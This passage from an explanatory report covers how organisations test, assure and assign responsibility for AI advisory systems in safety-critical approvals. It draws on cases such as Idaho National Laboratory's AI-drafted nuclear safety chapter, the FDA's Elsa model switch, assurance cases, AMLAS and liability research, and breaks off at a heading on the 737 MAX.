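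A trial with prepared cases can be much smaller. If engineers approve 40 percent of planted unsafe requests without the system and 20 percent with it, about 80 decisions in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The trial would need somewhat more if each engineer decides several cases. But engineers may be more careful when they know they are in a trial, and a short trial cannot detect a gradual loss of skill.

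Once the system is in use, the organisation can look for problems that only appear over time, such as a new material or a supplier whose quality is falling. Accidents are too rare to be a good warning sign. If a site approves 300 brackets a year, 1 percent of them wrongly, and each wrongly approved bracket has a 1 in 50 chance of breaking, one will break about every 17 years.

The site can also monitor signs such as the mix of incoming requests and how often engineers override the system. If overrides become less common, the system may have improved, or the engineers may have stopped checking it. Having other engineers decide some of the same requests without the system would help show which, but a small audit can easily miss rare errors. If 1 percent of approvals are wrong, a random sample of 30 has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them.

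Hospitals offer few examples to follow. The review of systems that predict when patients will get worse found only two groups that had reported the same performance measures before and after introducing the system. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor their models or decide when to retire them.

### Idaho's test of AI-written safety analysis

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could write part of a nuclear safety document. The team at Idaho National Laboratory used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter about DOME, a facility designed to host experimental reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. They assumed that DOME contained a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The tool writes an applicant's case for approval, but software that summarises applications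 for approvers could make the same kinds of error.

The team first had the Microsoft tool and two chatbots each write the section on the facility's major structures, then scored each version from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on four criteria.

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics (precise use of terms and units) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
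| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The most serious error concerned the leak limit for the containment building, which keeps radioactive material from escaping. The design allows up to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at the test pressure, but the Microsoft tool gave the limit as 10,500, a figure that appeared in none of the source documents. A reviewer who trusted the draft could have accepted a building that leaked almost twice the design limit.

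ChatGPT gave the correct limit and scored 5 for factual correctness, but did not mention the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. An approver would need to know about that omission but could not learn of it from the 5 or the average of 3.3. Claude's perfect score is for a single section, which is far too little to show how often it would make a serious error in a full application.

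Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. They found that it described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other types of reactor, and gave a power of 600 megawatts, 30 times what DOME can host. The chapter also contained few numbers, repeated itself, and included leftover instructions and parts of conversations between the tool's AI agents. Some of these problems came from the set-up. For example, the software that indexed the source documents could not read tables or images, and the people who wrote the prompts had no input from safety analysts.

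The analysts still considered the chapter a useful first draft and estimated that it would save about half the time needed to write one by hand. The team did not check this estimate by timing anyone turning the draft into a finished chapter, and the report doesn't give the number of analysts who took part.

The laboratory had planned a stricter test. In an earlier report also called *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing the AI's text with the approved safety analysis for DOME. Independent analysts would score the AI's text against a checklist, and Department of Energy staff would conduct a mock review. But the approved analysis followed an older template, so the team could not compare the two section by section. The analysts gave comments instead of scores, and the published evaluation does not include a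 mock review, so it provides useful examples of errors but no error rate.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, documents and search settings. If an organisation changes any of these, the system may give different advice about the same request. A prompt that asks for shorter answers may make the model leave out a warning. Adding 500 old concessions to the archive may push the most relevant precedent off the first page of results.

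The Idaho team saw such effects when it changed the search settings of the Microsoft tool. The tool divides documents into passages, which normally overlap. Without the overlap, the draft did not reliably reach the cooling systems. When the team lowered the minimum relevance of retrieved passages from 80 to 20 percent, the draft included plausible features that did not clearly come from the source documents. Drafts vary from run to run anyway, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The model was also about to change, because Microsoft's government cloud was due to retire GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, about a month after the team published its results.

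The FDA changed the main model behind its assistant, Elsa, at short notice. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Within days, the FDA announced in a banner on an internal website that Google's Gemini would replace Claude, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. One FDA employee said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", because staff had spent a year learning to write prompts for Claude.

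In *Elsa's AI Model Migration*, the lawyers Chew and Yang (2026) explain that developers had tuned Elsa's document search and prompts to Claude. They argue that the FDA should therefore validate the whole system again with Gemini. Even if Claude had made no serious errors in 300 test reviews, that result would not set an upper limit on Gemini's error rate. Staff could also get conflicting analyses if they used both models on the same application.

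The FDA launched its HALO data platform in May, so Elsa's document collection changed soon after its model did. If reviewers noticed more errors that summer, they could not easily tell whether the model or the documents were responsible. Experts who verify Elsa's output may catch individual errors, but their checks don't measure how often the new version makes them.

A new model may also have older information than the one it replaces. When the US State Department moved its chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, the chatbot's data went only as far as May 2024, according to an internal document described by TechRadar. An approval system with the same gap might apply the old version of a criterion that engineers tightened in 2025, unless its search program found the new version.

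An organisation can keep a sealed set of test requests whose safety it has already assessed and run every new version of the system on them. If a new version makes no wrongful approvals in 300 such cases, the 1 percent bound applies to it too, provided the cases still resemble current requests and nobody has used them to adjust the system. If developers rewrite a prompt until it passes those 300 cases, the result does not show that the system will perform as well on other requests.

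Fresh cases do not completely solve this problem. A system that wrongly approves 1 percent of requests has about a 5 percent chance of passing a 300-case test. If its developers retest it on new cases without improving it, it has an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

Littlewood and Wright therefore make the length of the next test depend on when the last one failed. In their example, which is similar to the Sizewell B test, the software must first pass 4,602 tests in a row. If it fails on test 1,000, it must pass another 5,635 after the repair, because an early failure suggests poor quality. If it fails on the last test, 2,033 more are enough. These figures assume that the repair does not introduce a new fault. Replacing the whole model could introduce many, so tests the old model passed should not shorten the testing of the new one.

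The organisation can also run the new version in shadow mode while approvers keep using the old one, then investigate every request on which the two differ. FDA staff had access to both Claude and Gemini for a time, so the agency could have made such a comparison. Chew and Yang found little public information about how Deloitte, the consulting firm that built Elsa, planned to test the new version or what results it would have to achieve.

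## Arguing that an advisory system is safe enough to use

Before an organisation starts using an advisory system, someone has to look beyond the test results and judge whether the tests were the right ones, whether they still apply and what else could go wrong. An assurance case sets out that reasoning in writing so that other people can check it for mistakes. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted an early version, the safety case, in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

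### The parts of an assurance case

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the system warns engineers about at least 99 percent of unsafe brackets". *Evidence* is an observation or measurement that bears on the claim, such as a test in which the system warned about all 300 unsafe brackets. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim, in this case the rule of three. An *assumption* is something the argument takes for granted, such as that the test brackets resemble the ones engineers will see. If a supplier switches to a new alloy, that assumption may fail, and the same test result would then no longer support the claim.

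A claim about a whole system is too broad to support directly. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore describes an assurance case as a hierarchy in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence.

### An assurance case for a concession adviser

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer receives 300 concession requests a year for brackets with misplaced holes. It wants its engineers to use a system that finds similar past concessions and recommends a disposition. Its top claim is:

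*For non-critical metal brackets with misplaced holes, approvals that engineers make with version 3 of the system are at least as safe as those they make without it.*

The claim covers one version and one kind of request, so the manufacturer would need a new argument for cracks or for version 4. The manufacturer also has to define "at least as safe", for example to mean that engineers approve no larger a share of unsafe requests. A system that led engineers to refuse everything would meet that definition, so the manufacturer should set a separate limit on refusals of safe requests.

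The table shows five sub-claims, with invented evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the past concessions are sound and still apply | A panel decided 200 of them again without seeing the original dispositions | The panel does not share the original engineers' mistakes | Moderate |
| **Model:** the system warns about at least 99% of unsafe brackets | It missed none of 300 in a test | The test flaws resemble real ones | Moderate |
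| **Interface:** engineers can see how a precedent differs from the new request | Engineers found the differences in user tests | They will look as carefully when they are busy | Moderate |
| **Approver:** engineers approve no more unsafe brackets with the system than without it | In a trial with 80 unsafe brackets per group, they approved 20% with it and 40% without it | They will behave the same way a year later | Weakest |
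| **Monitoring:** the manufacturer will notice a decline and withdraw the system in time | Staff plant test cases every month and have practised switching the system off | The planted cases will reveal a problem before unsafe parts fly | Weak |

The top claim depends most directly on the approver sub-claim, but the trial provides almost no evidence that engineers would catch the system's errors, even though its result looks impressive. If the system misses at most 1 percent of unsafe brackets, it probably gave a wrong recommendation for one or none of the 80 brackets in its group, so the trial measured how engineers respond to correct warnings. The manufacturer could test whether engineers catch errors by pairing some unsafe brackets with a recommendation to approve.

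The monitoring sub-claim matters because the other four describe the system only as it was at launch. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), some of them US Department of Defense staff, argue that any declaration of assurance must depend on continued work to maintain that assurance. For the manufacturer, this means rechecking the case whenever the model, the archive or the criterion changes.

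A tidy table can also hide a poor decision. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case as a formality to justify what they have already decided. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby propose that reviewers look for reasons why each claim might be false. For example, the manufacturer could ask an engineer from outside the project to find an unsafe bracket that the system would approve.

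### A real comparison with human reviewers

Claiming that a new process is "at least as safe as before" is attractive when nobody knows the right answers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a template for such claims in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They apply it to a government tender evaluation pilot in which a language model replaced one of the two officials who used to score each bid independently. On 200 synthetic cases, inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0 percent for two people and 2.8 percent for a person and the AI, so the researchers concluded that the new process was no worse.

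This is weak evidence of good decisions, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The acceptance limit was also generous, allowing inconsistency of up to 5 percent, two-thirds higher than the human pair's rate. The reviewers worked independently in the test, but the system is meant to assist the remaining official, who may then agree with it more often without making better decisions.

The team chose not to train the model on past tenders because that would have inflated its agreement with the reviewers. A concession adviser that retrieves past dispositions has this problem. Its manufacturer should put less weight on agreement and more on evidence from outside the archive, such as load tests.

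### Whether advice is safety-critical

The manufacturer might object that a tool that only advises does not need all this work. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person makes the decision.
2. That person would catch a wrong recommendation.
3. The tool therefore needs little assurance.

The first premise correctly describes who has authority. But the engineer bases the decision on what the tool displays, and even a tool that only ranks requests can determine how much attention each one gets. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) warn that complex systems can fail because their designers drew the system boundary too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm. If the manufacturer includes both the engineer and the tool within the boundary, a wrong recommendation is clearly a possible cause of a wrongful approval.

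The second premise is a prediction about behaviour, and the mammogram study and other experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt it. People can also miss errors despite plenty of contrary evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1989 Kegworth air crash, in which a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737 and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew earlier 737s, on which smoke would have suggested a fault on the right, so they shut down the right engine. Several instruments correctly indicated the left one, as did passengers and flight attendants, but the pilots kept to their first diagnosis. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died.

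Some advice is also hard to classify as right or wrong. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a decision support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. New hazards emerged only after doctors began using it. In one, the system correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue. A doctor who checked only the classification would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, an engineer might confirm that a cited concession exists without noticing that it covers only one of two flaws.

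The conclusion would follow if the second premise were true, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on that premise. Suppose the manufacturer will tolerate 0.5 percent of unsafe requests being wrongly approved, the limit used earlier for a test of 600 such requests. Assume for simplicity that engineers never dismiss a correct warning.

| Share of the system's misses that engineers catch | Share of unsafe requests the system may miss | Unsafe test cases needed, with no misses |
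|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 600 |
| Half | 1% | 300 |
| 95% | 10% | About 30 |

If engineers dependably check the tool's recommendations, the manufacturer needs much less evidence about the tool itself, but it has to show that the check is dependable. To support the 95 percent figure, it would need about 60 cases in which the tool wrongly recommended approval and the engineers rejected the recommendation every time. A manufacturer that argues that advice needs little assurance therefore has to do much of its testing on the engineers instead of the tool.

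### How aviation qualifies software tools

Aviation has long dealt with a similar question about the tools engineers use to write and check flight software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on airliners, developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualification must provide at least as much confidence as the step the tool replaces. There are five levels of qualification, with level 1 the most demanding, and the effort depends on what an error in the tool could do and how critical the flight software is.

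The table gives the levels for software whose failure could cause a crash. The last column is only an analogy, because the standard does not cover advice on concessions.

| What an error in the tool could do | Level | Comparable advice on a concession |
|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the flight software | 1 | A disposition that the engineer accepts without checking |
| Miss a fault, when engineers have also dropped other checks because of the tool | 4 | A precedent search that persuades the engineer to skip a stress calculation |
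| Miss a fault in the one check that the tool automates | 5 | A gap checker that replaces a manual check for missing measurements |
| Nothing, because someone verifies all the output | None needed | A stress calculation that the engineer repeats by another method |

Under these rules, the system can avoid qualification only if a defined activity would find its errors, so an engineer's signature is not enough. Reading a recommendation and agreeing with it would be a poor substitute. If the manufacturer wants to rely on its engineers to catch the system's mistakes, it should specify what they have to check, such as the load on the earlier bracket, and give them time to do it.

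The same tool can also need different amounts of assurance in different workshops. A precedent search adds little risk where engineers always calculate the stress themselves. If they gradually stop because the search seems reliable, the search becomes more critical even though its software has not changed. The manufacturer could detect this by recording how often engineers do the calculation.

### Rushby's case against relying on tests

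John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, and Robin Bloomfield have argued that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in any critical system. Catastrophic failures in airliners should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. A test long enough to support the airliner target would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

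Engineers make up for the limits of testing by studying the design. If their analysis leaves them 95 percent confident that the software contains no faults, then *n* hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours. With that confidence, if a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure is enough to begin service. Each year of safe flying then helps to support the prediction for the next.

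Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this shortcut is not available for learned systems, because engineers have no design they can study to rule out faults. They prefer to place little trust in the model and surround it with simpler components called *guards*. For the concession adviser, a guard could be an ordinary program that blocks "use as is" whenever a hole is closer to the edge than the manual allows. This check works regardless of how the model reached its recommendation. But it depends on correct measurements, and it cannot help with judgements that no written rule covers, which are often the reason for asking an expert.

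One reply is that we need far less confidence in a concession adviser than in a system that flies an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this. They think some decision support systems need only modest assurance, which statistically valid testing could provide, but they say typical AI benchmarks do not qualify as such testing. Their objection still applies to a small site that wants to show serious errors are very rare, because it sees too few cases to show this by testing.

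Another reply is that nobody can inspect an engineer's brain either, yet manufacturers trust engineers to approve parts. Bloomfield and Rushby answer, in part, that people understand one another by modelling what the other person knows and believes. An engineer can ask a colleague why a flaw seems harmless and notice a false belief in the answer. People and AI build different models of the world, so each may misjudge the other's behaviour. An organisation can also spread its decisions among engineers who make different mistakes, whereas one model may repeat the same mistake on every similar request.

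### AMLAS and the learned component

Researchers at the University of York take a more constructive approach, which starts from the learned component and collects evidence throughout its development. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages, shown here for the concession adviser:

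1. **Scope.** The team defines the system's role and the hazards to which it could contribute, such as an engineer's approval of a bracket that is too weak.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns each hazard into something measurable, such as warning about 99 percent of unsafe brackets even when a measurement is off by half a millimetre.
3. **Data.** It specifies what the training and test data must contain, such as enough examples of rare hole positions, and checks that they do.
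4. **Learning.** It trains the model and records why it chose that type of model and those settings.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the development test the model on new data, and use mathematical proof where they can.
6. **Deployment.** The team checks that the model still works inside the manufacturer's software. It also records assumptions, such as that suppliers measure in millimetres, and monitors whether they hold.

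Each stage comes with a template for part of the argument, which the team completes with its own evidence. If the team finds a problem at one stage, it may have to return to an earlier one. For instance, if verification shows that the model misses flaws near the bracket's corner, the team may need more data on corners.

AMLAS does not resolve Rushby's objection, because a team can complete all six stages without understanding how the trained model works. Its defenders can reply that the team has examined much more than test scores. A reviewer can trace a hazard to a requirement, then to the data and the test, and see where the argument fails. This traceability is valuable for an advisory system that needs modest assurance, but it would not justify a claim of one failure in a billion.

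The early stages of applying AMLAS can be the hardest. When another team used it for an AI system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment. A manufacturer would face the same difficulty if its engineers disagreed about which brackets were acceptable.

Paterson and colleagues designed the method mainly for traditional machine learning, not large language models. It would therefore suit the decision tree for turbine repair better than a chatbot that drafts rationales. They also list open questions, including how to set precise safety measures and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

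### The wider work system

Other researchers think assurance focuses too much on technology. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects that a York programme supported, in fields from healthcare to mining. Only one used a method for understanding the wider work system. That project, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, looked at the people involved, their tasks and tools, the organisation, the physical surroundings and outside influences.

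Such an analysis could find problems with the concession adviser that no test of the model would reveal. Suppose the manufacturer expects the tool to save time and cuts its team of engineers from six to three. The recommendations are as accurate as before, but each engineer now handles twice as many requests and stops phoning suppliers about odd measurements. Approvals could become less safe even though the evidence for the data, model and interface is unchanged.

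Both other camps can reply that they already accept this point. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against narrow boundaries. Paterson and colleagues state that safety is a property of the whole system and that teams must combine AMLAS with broader guidance. York has produced such guidance. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Safety of Autonomy* how AMLAS fits inside a larger method called SACE, which begins with the setting in which a system will operate. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) extend the whole-system approach to all kinds of AI, including general-purpose models, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Habli also helped write AMLAS and the review of the 22 projects, so the criticism comes partly from within the York school.

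The critics' best answer is that 21 of the 22 projects did not do what everyone recommends in principle. But some of those projects had narrower aims, such as studying the law on crewless ships. The review also assessed only in hindsight where a wider analysis might have helped, and did not test whether such an analysis leads to fewer accidents.

The human-centred criticism is probably the most important of the three for a tool that recommends dispositions to an engineer, because the weakest sub-claim is about the engineer's behaviour. Rushby's objection will matter more if the manufacturer later lets the system approve requests by itself, because there will be no engineer to catch its errors.

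### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists people or works with them as a team, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. An advisory system would therefore not be exempt merely because a person makes the decision. But the specifications are generic, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Whether a supplier's concession adviser has to comply will depend on those later rules.

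In a paper for a 2026 regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and noted that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little. The manufacturer's top claim is consistent with the first point, and its approver sub-claim addresses the second.

Nuclear regulators have so far relied more on guidance. The British, Canadian and US regulators published a joint paper in 2024 on what developers should consider when building AI for nuclear uses. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report that recommends analysing the entire system before the AI component. According to the report, people who supervise AI should be able to recognise its characteristic faults, which requires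 training beyond an instruction to stay alert. The report mostly assumes that a model stops learning before deployment, because showing that every later change is safe would probably be infeasible. On that view, an adviser that adjusted itself each time an engineer corrected it would be very hard to justify.

These documents concern AI in aircraft, nuclear plants and the organisations that run them. Adelard mentions AI that writes safety cases, which a regulator might then have to review. But none of the guidance is aimed at tools that regulators use in their own reviews, such as the NRC's SimplifAI. If SimplifAI fails to flag a missing analysis, the result could be the same as when an applicant's own tool misses it.

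More general rules cover some of these tools. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as safety. An agency could decide that a gap checker is not a principal basis for an approval because a reviewer still reads the application. The strength of that argument depends on how often reviewers find gaps the tool missed.

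## Who is accountable for an approval made with AI advice

Suppose an AI system recommends "use as is" for a bracket with a misplaced hole, an engineer accepts the recommendation, and the bracket breaks in flight. The engineer, the manufacturer, the supplier that drilled the hole and the company that built the software may all be responsible, but for different things.

### Four meanings of responsibility

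*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsible", drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The table applies a simplified version of these to the bracket.

| Meaning | Question | Who it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Whose actions contributed to it? | The supplier, the engineer and the software |
| Having a duty to prevent it | Whose job was it to stop this? | The engineer, who had to check the bracket, and the managers, who had to allow time for the check |
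| Having to explain the decision | Who must give reasons? | The engineer for accepting the bracket, and the managers for adopting the software |
| Being liable | Whom can a court punish or order to pay? | The manufacturer, the supplier, the software company or the engineer, depending on the law |

Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. Here the set might include the misplaced hole, a heavy load and the engineer's approval. If the engineer approved the bracket only because of the recommendation, the recommendation was a cause too. If the engineer had already decided to approve it, the recommendation probably made no difference.

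In a typical negligence claim in England or the United States, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. An engineer who made every check a competent engineer would make has probably not breached that duty, and so is unlikely to be liable in negligence even if the approval helped cause an accident.

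Engineers may have to explain an approval to an auditor even if nothing goes wrong. Porter and colleagues think it is fair to hold people morally responsible for an accident if they could have acted differently and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that they fell short of a duty or standard of care.

No legal system treats an AI system as a person that a court could hold liable. Porter and colleagues also argue that AI systems are not moral agents, because they cannot choose to act otherwise. Responsibility for a bad recommendation therefore has to lie with people and organisations.

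### What a signature means

The usual view of who is accountable for an AI-assisted approval runs as follows:

1. The approver signs the approval.
2. Signing means that the approver has judged the request independently.
3. The approver therefore answers for the result.

Many rules and professional writings hold people responsible for decisions they make with automated help. Guidance from England's National Health Service (NHS) requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* argues that clinicians who use an assistive tool will be liable even if the AI made the error, because they can assess the case themselves. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

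Holding the human approver accountable has advantages. Everyone knows before the decision who has to make it, and afterwards there is someone to question. An approver who expects to answer for an approval also has a reason to check it.

Requiring approvers to exercise independent judgement before they sign is sensible, but experiments on automation bias suggest that a signature may not show they did so. An organisation that wants to rely on the signature has to make independent judgement possible.

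The conclusion is also too broad. Approvers can reasonably answer for a decision, but its outcome depends partly on luck and on other people. Even if the approver is accountable, others may be too.

### Three difficult cases

A supervisor has 60 permit requests to decide in an eight-hour shift, which allows eight minutes for each. A proper check takes 20 minutes, so the supervisor can properly check only 24. The software wrongly recommends approving a welding job on a tank that nobody has cleaned. The supervisor follows the recommendation and signs the permit, and vapour in the tank explodes.

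The supervisor helped to cause the explosion and has to explain why they signed the approval. But Porter and colleagues argue that a duty should be achievable with the support available and should not conflict with the person's other duties. The supervisor could not properly judge all 60 requests with the support available, and the order to clear the queue by the end of the shift conflicted with the duty to judge them properly. The managers who set the workload therefore have at least as much to explain.

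That does not excuse the supervisor completely. If the supervisor could have left the less urgent requests until the next day or asked for help, they should explain why they did neither. If managers had punished people for doing either, the supervisor had much less control than the signature suggests.

**Overriding a right recommendation.** Suppose the software recommends scrapping a bracket, but an engineer approves the bracket and it breaks. The usual view fits this case best, because the engineer clearly made an independent judgement. But the engineer wasn't necessarily careless. They may have done a stress calculation that any competent colleague would have accepted, using a load figure that later proved wrong. Ignoring the recommendation on the grounds that the software always recommends scrapping would be much harder to defend.

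Fear of blame can discourage approvers from overriding AI advice, which makes their signatures weaker evidence of independent judgement. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about the legal risk of acting against an AI recommendation. A fair review would assess whether the decision was reasonable given what the approver knew, regardless of whether they followed the advice.

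**The approver may be unable to see why the system advised as it did.** If the software gives a bracket a 92 percent chance of being acceptable but no reasons, the engineer cannot check its reasoning for faults. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting dilemma for a clinician, who can treat the AI as a knowledgeable colleague or largely ignore it. Deciding first and then checking the AI's answer helps only when the two answers agree.

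Engineers often rely on instruments they do not fully understand, such as ultrasonic crack detectors. This is reasonable if someone has tested the instrument for the job and the engineer knows its limits. Relying on an unexplained AI recommendation could be reasonable under the same conditions, but the people who tested and adopted the software would have to answer for its reliability, and the engineer would have to answer for using it within its limits. If nobody can show that the software works on this kind of bracket, the engineer needs reasons for approval that do not depend on it.

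### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator had little control over. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

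One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had indeed made a serious mistake. But the control room had no direct reading of an important water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a pipe that later helped start the accident.

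The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had a similar problem in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, made the warning start again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already started to replace that type of sensor on other aircraft.

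Elish studied how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, and did not examine legal liability. The pattern is also not universal. After the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months examining them and had found the manufacturer at fault.

However, the law can follow the same pattern. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver was negligent, but note that the driver alone bore criminal liability and Uber faced no charges.

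The usual view can be defended well for many concessions and licence reviews, because the approvers have more control than the Air France pilots did. An engineer, for example, can ask for another measurement and leave the bracket in the warehouse until the result arrives. This defence is weak for the permit supervisor, who has eight minutes per request.

### Why claimants may sue the clinician

Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians may become *liability sinks*, absorbing legal liability for AI errors.

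In England, a patient can sue a doctor more easily than the company that supplied the software. A negligence claim against the doctor relies on familiar kinds of evidence, while a claim against the company requires proof of a specific defect in the product, which may need expensive experts. English product liability law dates from 1987 and appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. Whether a product is defective also depends on its condition when supplied, so a harmful later update may not count. If the doctor has to pay damages, their contract with the software company may prevent them from recovering part of the money from it.

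The hospital usually pays, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence, but a court must first find that the employee was at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that a lawsuit can harm a clinician personally and professionally, whoever pays. Software companies also have little financial reason to improve their products if someone else always bears the cost of errors.

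The argument applies less directly to engineers. The family of someone killed by a broken bracket would probably sue the aircraft's manufacturer or the airline, because those companies have money and legal duties of their own. The engineer is more likely to lose a job or the authority to approve parts. Someone who signs a permit for dangerous work could also face prosecution.

The University of York's Shared CAIRE project examined how six AI decision-support tools affected clinicians. Clinicians and actors playing patients both worried about what would happen when the clinician and the tool disagreed, and all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This is evidence of what people expect, not of how courts decide, but the expectation can change how clinicians use the advice.

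Lawton and colleagues propose that AI should often predict the effects of each option rather than recommend one. For a patient with diabetes, it could predict how each treatment would affect blood sugar and the risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. They admit that the doctor might still be liable, but think this would be fairer because the doctor would understand the decision and have real control over it.

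The equivalent for a concession is software that shows similar precedents and the load on each bracket. An engineer could more reasonably answer for a decision made that way. But the choice of precedents can also influence the decision, so the developers would still have to answer for a search that left out the most important one.

### When human oversight excuses a flawed tool

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the promise of a human check can itself do harm. Green examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and compared them with research on how people use such tools. The argument has three steps:

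1. People cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. A rule that requires them to do so makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt.
3. When it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green's clearest example comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". He had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable tool.

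Green also criticises a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The court let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it is not allowed to change a sentence. To improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and judicial discretion does not then remove its errors.

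Manufacturers face the same difficulty. If they tell customers that a concession adviser improves engineers' decisions, they cannot then tell a court that it did not influence those decisions.

The claim that people cannot catch mistakes is too strong as a general rule. Green cites one study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and people and AI together sometimes do better than either would alone. Removing the approver would also leave nobody to notice what the software had missed. Green accepts this and does not propose leaving decisions to algorithms.

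The proposed remedy is *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Private manufacturers are unlikely to seek public approval for their software, but they could have an independent safety board review their evidence. The managers who adopted the system would then have to explain that decision, which is separate from the engineer's.

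### Delegated approvals before the 737 MAX crashes

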